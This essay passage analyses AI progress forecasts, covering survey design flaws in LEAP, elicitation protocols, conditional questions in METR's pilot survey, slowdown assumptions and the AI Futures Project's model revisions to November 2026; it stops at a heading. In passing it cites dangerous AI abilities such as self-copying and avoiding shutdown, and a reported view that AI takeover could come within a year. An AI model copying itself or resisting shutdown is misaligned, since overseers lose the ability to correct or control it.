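The average in the second row is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25%. All three panellists could answer "30%", but only the one who expects the panel to be unanimous and right assigns a 30% probability to rapid progress.

Even that panellist could reasonably answer 0% instead of 30%, because they expect the share to be either 0% or 100% and think 0% is more likely. Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, while someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

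The best answer depends on the scoring rule. The blogger titotal notes in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025) that the institute penalises the square of the error, which makes the average share the best answer. If the penalty were the size of the error instead, the panellist in the first row should answer 0%. Probably few people worked this out during the survey, especially as the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages.

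titotal found a further reading in the institute's own white paper. A footnote described the question as one about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario, which a reader could take to mean the chance that it gets the most votes. This would not equal the panellist's own probability either. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects the panel's verdict to be wrong one time in ten, should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question in this way.

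The institute defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so it could not score a direct question about progress, but it can count votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful estimate of what the other experts will say.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to be scored on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers, and others on how well they predicted outcomes that could be checked. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group that was not accountable for either. This supports the institute's wish to reward panellists for predicting the panel, but a share of votes is still not a probability. A forecaster who predicts that others will say 30% is at least estimating a probability,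 whereas the LEAP question asked how many people would reach a certain verdict after the fact.

In early December 2025 the institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger replied that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts this and notes that the question was one of 18, though one of the few about AI progress in general. The correction describes the question accurately, but the experts' probability of rapid progress still can't be determined from the answers, because nobody knows which question each expert answered. titotal suggests asking for that probability directly and adding questions that the institute can score, such as how many panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid.

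Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It included robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Making this the lowest option could lead panellists to forecast faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people disagree this much about the present, they are unlikely to be unanimous in 2030, so the first row of the table is the least realistic.

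The Forecasting Research Institute used a better form in spring 2026, when it asked whether a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That either will or won't happen, so the answer is a real probability, although it is still about the panel's opinion. The date that goes with it needs the correction for "never" given earlier.

### A protocol for asking about the loop

Several established methods help catch such problems before anyone publishes a number. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") collects private estimates before and after a discussion and averages the second set. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts make private judgements and then meet with a facilitator, who helps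 them agree on a single probability distribution.

Suppose an organiser wants to know when AI research at the leading company will reach parity. A sound protocol could combine these methods as follows.

1. Participants warm up on 20 questions whose answers the organiser already knows, such as last year's spending on data centres. For each, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. About 18 of the 20 ranges should contain it. Someone who manages only 11 learns that their ranges are too narrow before they start on the real question.

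2. The organiser gives them a few borderline cases and asks which ones would count as parity. If they disagree, the organiser rewrites the definition.

3. Each participant privately gives the probability of parity by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035. On a separate page, they give the years by which the probability reaches 10%, 25% and 50%, with "never" as an option. Half the group gets the two pages in the opposite order.

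4. The organiser plots both sets of answers on one chart for each participant. Someone might have given 15% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2035, but also have named 2028 for 25% and 2031 for 50%. These can't all be right. The participant decides which numbers to change, because an automatic average would hide the reason for the conflict. They may have forgotten, for instance, to allow for "never" when they named the years.

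5. Participants write down their best reason for an earlier date, their best reason for a later one, and what evidence would change their minds.

6. Everyone sees all the answers and reasons without names. A junior researcher can then contradict the head of a laboratory, and the head of a laboratory can depart from the company's public position.

7. Participants answer again in private. The organiser publishes the exact wording, both rounds and every individual curve, along with the median.

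Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only one form of the question. This was the right way to measure the effect of form, but it meant that no respondent could compare their answers to both forms and reconcile them. A protocol meant to produce a forecast needs to ask each person both forms.

This takes much longer per question than LEAP does, so it suits a few important questions and a small group. METR's pilot survey, with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, was about the right size. Delphi can also work with larger groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it with 272 experts, though only nine reported working at a frontier AI company.

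### How far such protocols can be trusted

In experiments on questions with known answers, Delphi groups have usually been somewhat more accurate than a plain average of independent estimates. A simple median of independent answers is already hard to improve on. The evidence for the individual steps of the Delphi method is less clear. Forecasters disagree about how much training in probability and working in teams improve accuracy, even on geopolitical questions, which are the most studied.

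LEAP deliberately does not have its panellists exchange views. According to Murphy and colleagues, debate in one of the institute's earlier tournaments generally did not resolve disagreements. That is a good reason not to expect debate to produce agreement about the loop, but exchanging views can be useful even when people still disagree. If LEAP's panellists had seen one another's reasons for their answers to the scenario question, some would probably have noticed that they had interpreted the question differently.

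Exchanging arguments can also do harm, because a confident but mistaken one may mislead the whole group. Publishing both rounds lets readers see when this may have happened. For this subject, I would leave out SHELF's last step, in which the group agrees on a single distribution. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need a consensus less than they need to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values. If half the group expects parity by 2029 and the other half expects it after 2045, a single distribution would hide that split.

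The greatest limitation is that nearly all the evidence comes from questions resolved within hours or months. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for long-range risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The start of the loop may also happen only once, and one event can't show whether a 30% forecast was right. Checking that requires many events that the forecaster gave 30%, to see whether about 30% of them happen.

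A good record on short-term questions may not help much either. Murphy and colleagues report no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs in an earlier tournament that covered AI and other risks. The most accurate forecasters therefore did not favour one side of the long-term disagreements.

A protocol can remove misreadings, careless numbers and some overconfidence, but it can't settle whether AI will acquire research taste by 2029 or what the value of r is. Two forecasters could do equally well in the warm-up, give consistent answers to both forms of the question and read each other's reasons, and still give probabilities of 10% and 60%.

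## Conditional questions and the source of disagreement

When two forecasters give an event Y probabilities of 10% and 60%, splitting the forecast in two can show where they disagree. Each gives the probability of some earlier event X, and then the probability of Y if X happens. X might be that AI matches the research taste of the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and Y that the pace of progress at least triples by the end of 2029.

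A third number, the probability of Y if X does not happen, completes the calculation. The law of total probability connects all of them:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y if X) + P(not X) × P(Y if not X)

The table shows three invented forecasters who think a tripling is impossible unless AI gains taste first, which makes the last term zero.

| Forecaster | Chance of X | Chance of Y if X | Overall chance of Y |
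|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Doubts that AI will gain taste | 13% | 80% | about 10% |
| Doubts that taste will triple the pace | 75% | 13% | about 10% |

The two doubters both give an overall probability of 10%, but for unrelated reasons. If AI passes a convincing test of research taste in 2027, the person who doubted its taste should move to 80%, while the person who doubted the speed-up should move only to 13%. The second person may think a shortage of compute for experiments will hold progress back, in which case only evidence about compute could change their mind much.

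The condition X doesn't have to cause the outcome Y. If AI gains research taste by 2027, this also suggests that AI is improving quickly in general, and a forecaster should take that into account. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to find informative questions about AI risk, let participants choose conditions that were only signs of the outcome.

### What METR asked

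METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach in their pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, published in August 2025. The experts had either done technical research on AI or forecast its progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three others had research experience in machine learning.

The main question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is the threefold pace mentioned earlier.

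The whole two-year period has to end before 2029, so it must begin by January 2027. If progress in 2027 is twice as fast as the 2018–2024 average, progress in 2028 has to be four times as fast as that average. If 2027 only matches the average, 2028 has to be five times as fast. A feedback loop that took off in the second half of 2028 would probably come too late to count.

Growth from any source counts toward a "yes", including growth from a much larger budget for chips. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and expected the most acceleration in improvements made after the main training run. Their forecasts are therefore mostly about better methods, but a "yes" would not by itself show that AI had caused the acceleration.

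METR defines the growth in effective compute between an old model and a better new one by imagining a team that has only the algorithms from the old model's time. The growth is the factor by which this team would have to increase its compute to match the new model, if it had about three months to adapt to the larger amount.

Judging whether two models perform equally well is harder. Earlier research often measured how well models predict text, which misses the gains from reasoning training and other later improvements. METR instead specified a hypothetical panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. Two competent panels could easily disagree, especially about models six years apart. Nobody can check the answer by experiment either, since that would require training a model using 2018 methods and an enormous amount of compute.

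### The results

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above people on day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | No agreement, some much more sceptical |

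These answers come from 18 people, and METR calls them only suggestive. With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person can change it a lot. If the middle two answers were 15% and 25%, and the expert at 15% changed to 25%, the median would rise from 20% to 25%. METR warns that some of the group figures are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

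The day-long tasks come from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and the hypothetical score was 1.4. One participant described this as roughly the average of the best human scores and thought AI was very likely to reach it. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-bench* also expected a high score soon. In 2025, their median date was March 2027, though only 13 people had made forecasts.

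If a forecaster already expects an event, learning that it has happened can't raise their probability of another event much. If someone gives the score a 90% chance and the threefold pace a 20% chance, learning that AI has reached the score can raise the latter to at most 22% (20 / 0.9). But another participant gave the score only "at least 50%". At exactly 50%, the ceiling would be 40%, so prior expectation alone would not explain a small change. This participant also expected some training to the test, even if unintentional, which would raise the score without making AI much better at research. Another comment was that the benchmark seems to capture little of the novelty and open-ended planning that AI research needs.

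A useful condition has to be uncertain as well as relevant. McCaslin and colleagues measure a question's usefulness by its "value of information", which is how much learning the answer would change a forecaster's belief on average. Events that are almost certain to happen, or almost certain not to, score low. They interviewed 24 people about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated how informative the questions were. Those that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Learning the answer to even the best question in the comparison would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

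### Testing the medians

The law of total probability allows a rough check on the pilot's numbers. Let X be the event that AI beats researchers on month-long projects, and Y the event that the threefold pace occurs. P(Y if not X) can't be negative, so P(X) can be at most P(Y) / P(Y if X). This ceiling is 44% (8 / 18) for the superforecasters and 98% (20 / 20.5) for the experts.

The published medians don't include the chance of X. For any assumed chance of X, the law gives the implied probability of Y if AI does not beat the researchers.

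| Assumed chance of X | Experts: chance of Y without X | Superforecasters: chance of Y without X |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.9% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 19.7% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 18% | Impossible |
| 95% | 10.5% | Impossible |

The superforecasters' column makes sense, because they could think that AI has a 20% to 40% chance of beating researchers on such projects and that a threefold pace is unlikely if it doesn't.

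The numbers in the experts' column would be strange coming from a single person, who would have to be almost certain that AI will beat the researchers or else believe that this makes almost no difference to the pace of progress. The first view would have required great confidence in 2025, and the second would be odd for someone who expects automated research to speed up progress.

The most likely explanation is that no single expert held this set of numbers, since the medians can come from different people, as in the AGI survey. Three more invented forecasters, who again all think Y is impossible without X, show how far a set of medians can be from any one person's numbers.

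| Forecaster | Chance of X | Chance of Y if X | Overall chance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Carla | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Median | 30% | 20% | 18% |

Every row except the last satisfies the law. Anyone who saw only the medians for Y (18%) and for Y if X (20%) would conclude that the group gave X a chance of up to 90%, but its median for X was 30%. Multiplying the medians for X and for Y if X gives 6%, a third of the median for Y.

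Averages don't solve the problem. McCaslin and colleagues note that the average changes in a group's beliefs sometimes lead to a quite different conclusion from calculations made for each person. An organiser should therefore check each participant's answers before combining them. Suppose someone gives Y a 20% chance overall, but also gives X a 50% chance, and Y a 30% chance if X happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. These answers are inconsistent, because the last three imply a 25% chance of Y.

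The ceilings of 44% and 98% are best read as a warning, not as limits on what any participant believed or as proof that the experts were incoherent.

### Where the experts and superforecasters part

METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long research projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. This holds if AI can compete, because the gap between the medians then shrinks from 12 points to 2.5.

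If AI fails, the gap could grow. Suppose the medians belonged to an expert who gives X a 50% chance and a superforecaster who gives it 20%. After a failure, the expert would still be at 19.5% and the superforecaster would drop to 5.5%, leaving them 14 points apart, compared with 2.5 after a success. Before the result is known, the superforecaster should expect a gap of 11.7 points (0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 14), barely below today's 12, and the expert should expect 8.25. A condition can therefore bring two people's forecasts close together under one outcome and still leave a large expected gap overall.

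The same institute had already found that one question rarely settles a large disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work in 2023 by 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. They looked for questions due to resolve by 2030 that would most change their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

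The institute explains this by saying that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This seems to describe the debate about catastrophe, where the questions that mattered most to each side were mostly different. It is not a general rule, because the optimist and the person who doubts AI's taste in the first table are 50 points apart, and one test would bring them together.

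METR's expert-panel condition points to a second disagreement about the feedback loop. If AI can replace human researchers, the first step of the loop has largely happened, but some superforecasters still doubted that progress would triple. They may have doubted the panel's judgement, or expected compute and slow experiments to limit the speed-up. The experts treated replacement as much stronger evidence than success on month-long projects, since their median rose above 50% given replacement but stayed near 20% given success on the projects. They evidently thought AI could beat people at substantial projects while people still did much of the research.

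The groups differed most about what would follow from acceleration. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within one year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for all four events, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that AI progress was three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained, so their main disagreement here is about how faster AI progress would affect the world. The superforecasters cited physical and technical barriers and human intervention as limits on those effects.

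Some of this gap may come from the two groups reading the condition differently. The experts generally assumed that a threefold pace implied AGI, while the superforecasters were split. Two people who agree about AGI's effects could therefore give different answers because only one assumed AGI. Asking separately for the chance of AGI given a threefold pace, and for the effects given AGI, would show whether this was the reason.

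Near-term accuracy has not settled which side to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected very capable AI by 2030 forecast progress in 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. This fits the idea that people can roughly agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what follows from them, but it doesn't show that the two groups made similar forecasts, because one could have guessed too high and the other too low.

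### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a condition lets technology forecasters set aside a political question they may know little about. It also suits this group because they are urging the industry to pause, which would make the condition false.

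A reader who wants the overall probability has to put the possibility of a slowdown back in. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the event happens by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. They also think there is a 20% chance of a slowdown before then, and a 30% chance that the event still happens in time if there is one. The overall probability is then

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

Without the 30%, the reader would still know that the answer lies between 56% and 70%, as long as a slowdown can't make the event more likely. If the chance of a slowdown were 50%, the range would widen to 35–70%. Only slowdowns that begin early enough count. A treaty has no effect on a forecast for 2028 if it is signed in 2030 or after the event has happened.

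This calculation can go wrong if a slowdown is more likely when AI is advancing quickly. In that case, a forecaster can read "if nobody slows down" in two ways. It could describe a world where people were free to slow down and chose not to, perhaps because progress was too slow to frighten them. It could also be an instruction to ignore the possibility of a slowdown.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without a slowdown, the event has a 90% chance of happening by the deadline if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Governments impose a slowdown in 40% of the fast cases, which lowers the event's chance from 90% to 30%, and in none of the slow cases. A forecaster who ignores slowdowns should say 60%, the average of 90% and 30%. But progress is fast in only 30 of every 80 cases without a slowdown, so the probability conditional on no slowdown is 52.5%.

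The overall chance of a slowdown is 20%, and the correct overall probability of the event is 48% (0.8 × 52.5% + 0.2 × 30%). Using 60% in place of 52.5% would give 54%, which is six points too high. Forecasters should therefore say which meaning they intend. Models of AI progress usually give the second kind of number, because they leave out political reactions.

The condition also leaves some slowdowns in. A shortage of chips or money is not deliberate, so the forecast still has to allow for it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows why such a shortage could have a large effect. In its model, AI's abilities depend on effective compute, and A, the multiplier from better algorithms, grows at the rate

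dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute for experiments, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much experiments help. For algorithms to keep improving at a steady percentage rate, that rate must equal λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training compute and experiment compute both grow half as fast, algorithmic progress eventually halves too. The shortage then slows both factors in effective compute, although the effect on algorithms takes time to appear.

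### What counts as a slowdown

By late 2026, a deliberate slowdown was a real possibility. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed a petition by laboratory staff calling for ways to pace AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes slowing it enough to manage the risks.

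In that essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the main training run) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

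Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a far smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, and experiments still produce better algorithms that can go into the training run when it starts.

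Both descriptions can be right, because six weeks may matter a lot to a company's market position but hardly affect the date when AI can automate research. Still, the descriptions show that two people could disagree about whether the condition "no substantial deliberate slowdown" had already failed in November 2026.

Lifland expects larger effects from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day period as an experiment. If it applied throughout the acceleration, the forecasting model predicts a median delay of about two weeks to full automation of AI research, and about four weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for legislation, would delay full automation by about two months and the later milestone by about 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate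 generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland describes both delays as highly uncertain.

A forecaster can turn such delays into probabilities by shifting the cumulative curve later. Suppose someone's probability rises evenly by 30 percentage points during 2028. A delay of two or three days lowers the figure for the end of that year by about 0.2 points, which is too little to notice, while a two-month delay lowers it by five points. A question that assumes no substantial slowdown could therefore define one with a threshold, such as a legal or voluntary halt to frontier research at the leading company lasting at least 60 days. A halt to pretraining alone would not count.

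## Forecasts from models, from judgement and from inside information

A published forecast of the feedback loop can be a date from a computer model, a person's view after weighing everything they know, or an opinion based on evidence that outsiders can't see. The first two can differ by more than a year even when they come from the same person. With Eli Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave late 2030 as the median date for an automated coder, but his own median was mid-2032. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers then mistook the date on the model's website for Daniel Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's settings by default.

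### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete. The forecaster extends the trend and guesses what horizon an automated coder would need. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability, the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, and an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours. The horizon would then have to double 12.6 times, which would take 69 months.

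Kokotajlo revised both numbers in April 2026. He shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR had updated its measurements. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he also cut the required horizon from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With both changes, the same illustration gives 44 months. About a third of the difference comes from the shorter required horizon, which was not set by any measurement.

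A straight extrapolation in calendar time leaves out the feedback loop, so the model makes AI's abilities depend on effective compute instead. The calculation then runs in a circle:

1. AI agents and human programmers together supply coding labour, which gets experiments built faster.
2. The supply of compute limits how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one.
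3. The results make AI software more efficient. Together with growth in training compute, this raises effective compute.
4. Higher effective compute means better coding and better taste, so the next round starts with more research labour.

Ideas get harder to find with each round, and growth in compute and staff may slow. Both effects work against the acceleration. The model also allows the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially even without help from automation. The project argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite.

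After the automated coder arrives, further gains in coding matter less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Progress towards a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) then depends mainly on how good the AI's research taste already is and how fast it improves. Once AI does all the research, some simulations reach superintelligence within months. In others the acceleration fades, and the company needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

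The project took some of the model's parameters from data and calls the rest intuitive guesses. To get a distribution, the forecaster gives each uncertain parameter a range of values. The computer draws one value from each range, runs the model forward, records the dates and repeats this many times. If half the runs reach an automated coder by the end of 2030, the median date is the end of 2030. The spread of dates therefore reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not the possibility that the equations are wrong.

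In August 2026 the project added two other ways to locate the automated coder, one based on companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues give a simple version of the second method. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so they assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

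Kokotajlo guessed an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. Reaching the required uplift takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The evidence he considered for the current uplift ranged much more widely. An Anthropic staff survey from April gave an average of 4x, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The table keeps his other two guesses and changes only the uplift in August 2026.

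| Uplift in August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 4x | September 2027 |
| 2x | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods (time horizon, uplift and revenue) gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people would be. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, but admit they may still have been biased towards their existing views.

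### What the forecasters change by hand

Lifland set his December 2025 median later than the model's, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. His experience with the project's April 2025 model supported this. That model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he had said 2030, and by December he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He also worried that a shortage of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately, would slow progress. For the period after the automated coder, he adjusted toward faster progress, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, mostly because the model leaves out automation in chip design and production.

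Kokotajlo's intuition that the automated coder could not be more than five years away clashed with the model, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong: "I'm mostly just going with what the model says rather than my intuitions". His published view was therefore close to a model output, while Lifland's was further from one. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought his own version of the model was overconfident, so he reduced its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

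Such adjustments are hard for outsiders to check, but dropping them would not make a forecast more objective. Someone who publishes the raw output is in effect assuming that the equations omit nothing important. In August 2026, the project found that its model had omitted the time needed to retrain AI with new algorithms. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The forecasts from April 2025 to August 2026

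The table gives the two main forecasters' own medians. The event being forecast varies from row to row, so not every difference between rows means that a forecaster changed their mind.

| Published | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
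| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | In 2027 | In 2027 |

Even in April 2025, some contributors expected much later dates. FutureSearch, which had supplied some of the forecasts behind the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, objected that "real world experiments take weeks, months, or years to get results".

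The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its old model did. Most of that shift came from better modelling of how partial automation speeds up research. The project says these changes affected its views more than the new evidence from 2025 did. A forecast can therefore move by years because the model changed, even if little has happened in the world.

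Evidence mattered more in the spring of 2026, when coding agents improved faster than the project had expected. The August changes were smaller. Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated in February that progress was at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they raised this to about 75% in July. At that rate the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### November 2026

Less than three months after the August forecasts, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The most aggressive of their August model distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

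On 10 November all the authors forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance that a SAR would arrive before 2029. Lifland's change was larger than the table suggests, because in August he had put even an automated coder, an easier milestone, at January 2030, with only a 10% chance by June 2027.

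The new dates came from several methods.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does at each level of autonomy | Late 2027 |
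| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The update gives two dates for the second method, July and September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters by using ranges instead of single best guesses. Most of the simple methods assume that automation won't speed things up further, which would make their dates too late. The last one relies on staff reports, which may be too optimistic and make its date too early.

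The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. To get it, the project discarded every simulation that didn't show the acceleration METR had implied. In the August version with Kokotajlo's settings, that would leave fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs. The surviving runs have unusual parameter values, and the method assumes that those values, together with the original equations, describe the real world. If the model failed because its equations left something out, filtering would leave the omission in place, attribute the missing factor's effect to AI and project that effect forward. The date also depends on what else the simulations have to match. When the project also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the SAR arrived later.

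The methods also share much of their evidence. The index, the staff reports and the autonomy figures all come from Anthropic. If something specific to that company made progress in 2026 look fast, most of the forecast dates would be too early.

### How much a forecast should be expected to move

By the law of total probability, a coherent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. If they are sure that next month they will think AI research is more likely to begin accelerating itself, they already have a reason to think so now.

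This doesn't rule out large jumps. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR before 2029 a 50% chance. They also see a 4% chance that a report like METR's will appear, which would raise their forecast to 85%. If no such report appears, their forecast should drop to about 48.5%. The 96% chance of falling by about 1.5 points balances the 4% chance of rising by 35. A forecaster who makes many predictions will sometimes see a 4% event happen, so one large jump doesn't show that they were incoherent.

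The rule applies to probabilities of a fixed event, not to median dates. Someone who gives a 60% chance to 2027 and a 40% chance to 2040 has a median of 2027. When they learn which year is right, their median will either stay at 2027 or move to 2040, so they can coherently expect it to move later on average. The project's medians therefore can't be tested directly against the rule.

The direction of its revisions doesn't show much either. The dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" If every revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

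A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's February grading asked how volatile their estimates were in response to each new data point. One test of volatility is to add up the squares of all the changes in a forecaster's probability until the answer is known. If the forecaster is coherent and starts at probability p, the total should be p(1 − p) on average. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, that is 0.25. A single 35-point jump contributes 0.12, about half of that total. Ten jumps of 20 points would contribute 0.4, which would suggest that the forecaster was overreacting to noise. One sequence can exceed the average by chance, so the test needs a long record, with published probabilities for the same event each time.

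The November jump has two main explanations. METR's report may have contained news that no reasonable forecaster would have expected, or the August model may have been too confident, assigning 4% to something that should have been given 20% or 30%.

Bayes' rule shows how much the surprise should count against the model. Suppose that in August you were 80% confident that the model was sound and that the right probability really was 4%. You gave the other 20% to the model missing something important, in which case an acceleration this large had a 30% chance. After seeing the acceleration, your confidence in the model should fall to 35%:

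(0.8 × 4%) / (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%) = 35%

METR's estimate could also be too high. METR said 1.3x would not have surprised it, and if the true figure is near that, the model's failure is much smaller.

I find overconfidence in the model the more convincing explanation, although there was real news too. In 2025, changing the equations alone had moved the dates by years, so a distribution that varied only the parameters was very likely to be too narrow. The under-4% figure came from such a distribution, before anyone had adjusted it by hand. The project looked for what had gone wrong in both the parameters and the equations, but reached no strong conclusion. Until it does, the new dates rest either on a model with a known but unidentified fault or on simple extrapolations that replace it.

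### Mowshowitz's criticism

Mowshowitz thinks the updates went in the right direction but came too late. To him they looked like "people fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. His first reaction to the report's main finding, posted on his blog on 9 November, was that it "seems like what has been obviously happening".

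If he is right, many forecasters broke the rule above, because they could have predicted the direction of their own change. But the companies' statements hadn't settled the matter. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace, and a company's description of its own success is weaker evidence than the same description from a visitor who has seen the data. Some of the change in November was therefore a reasonable response to stronger evidence.

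Mowshowitz also warns against overreacting. He puts a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Others went further, and he reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw potential for an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

### Patel's change of mind

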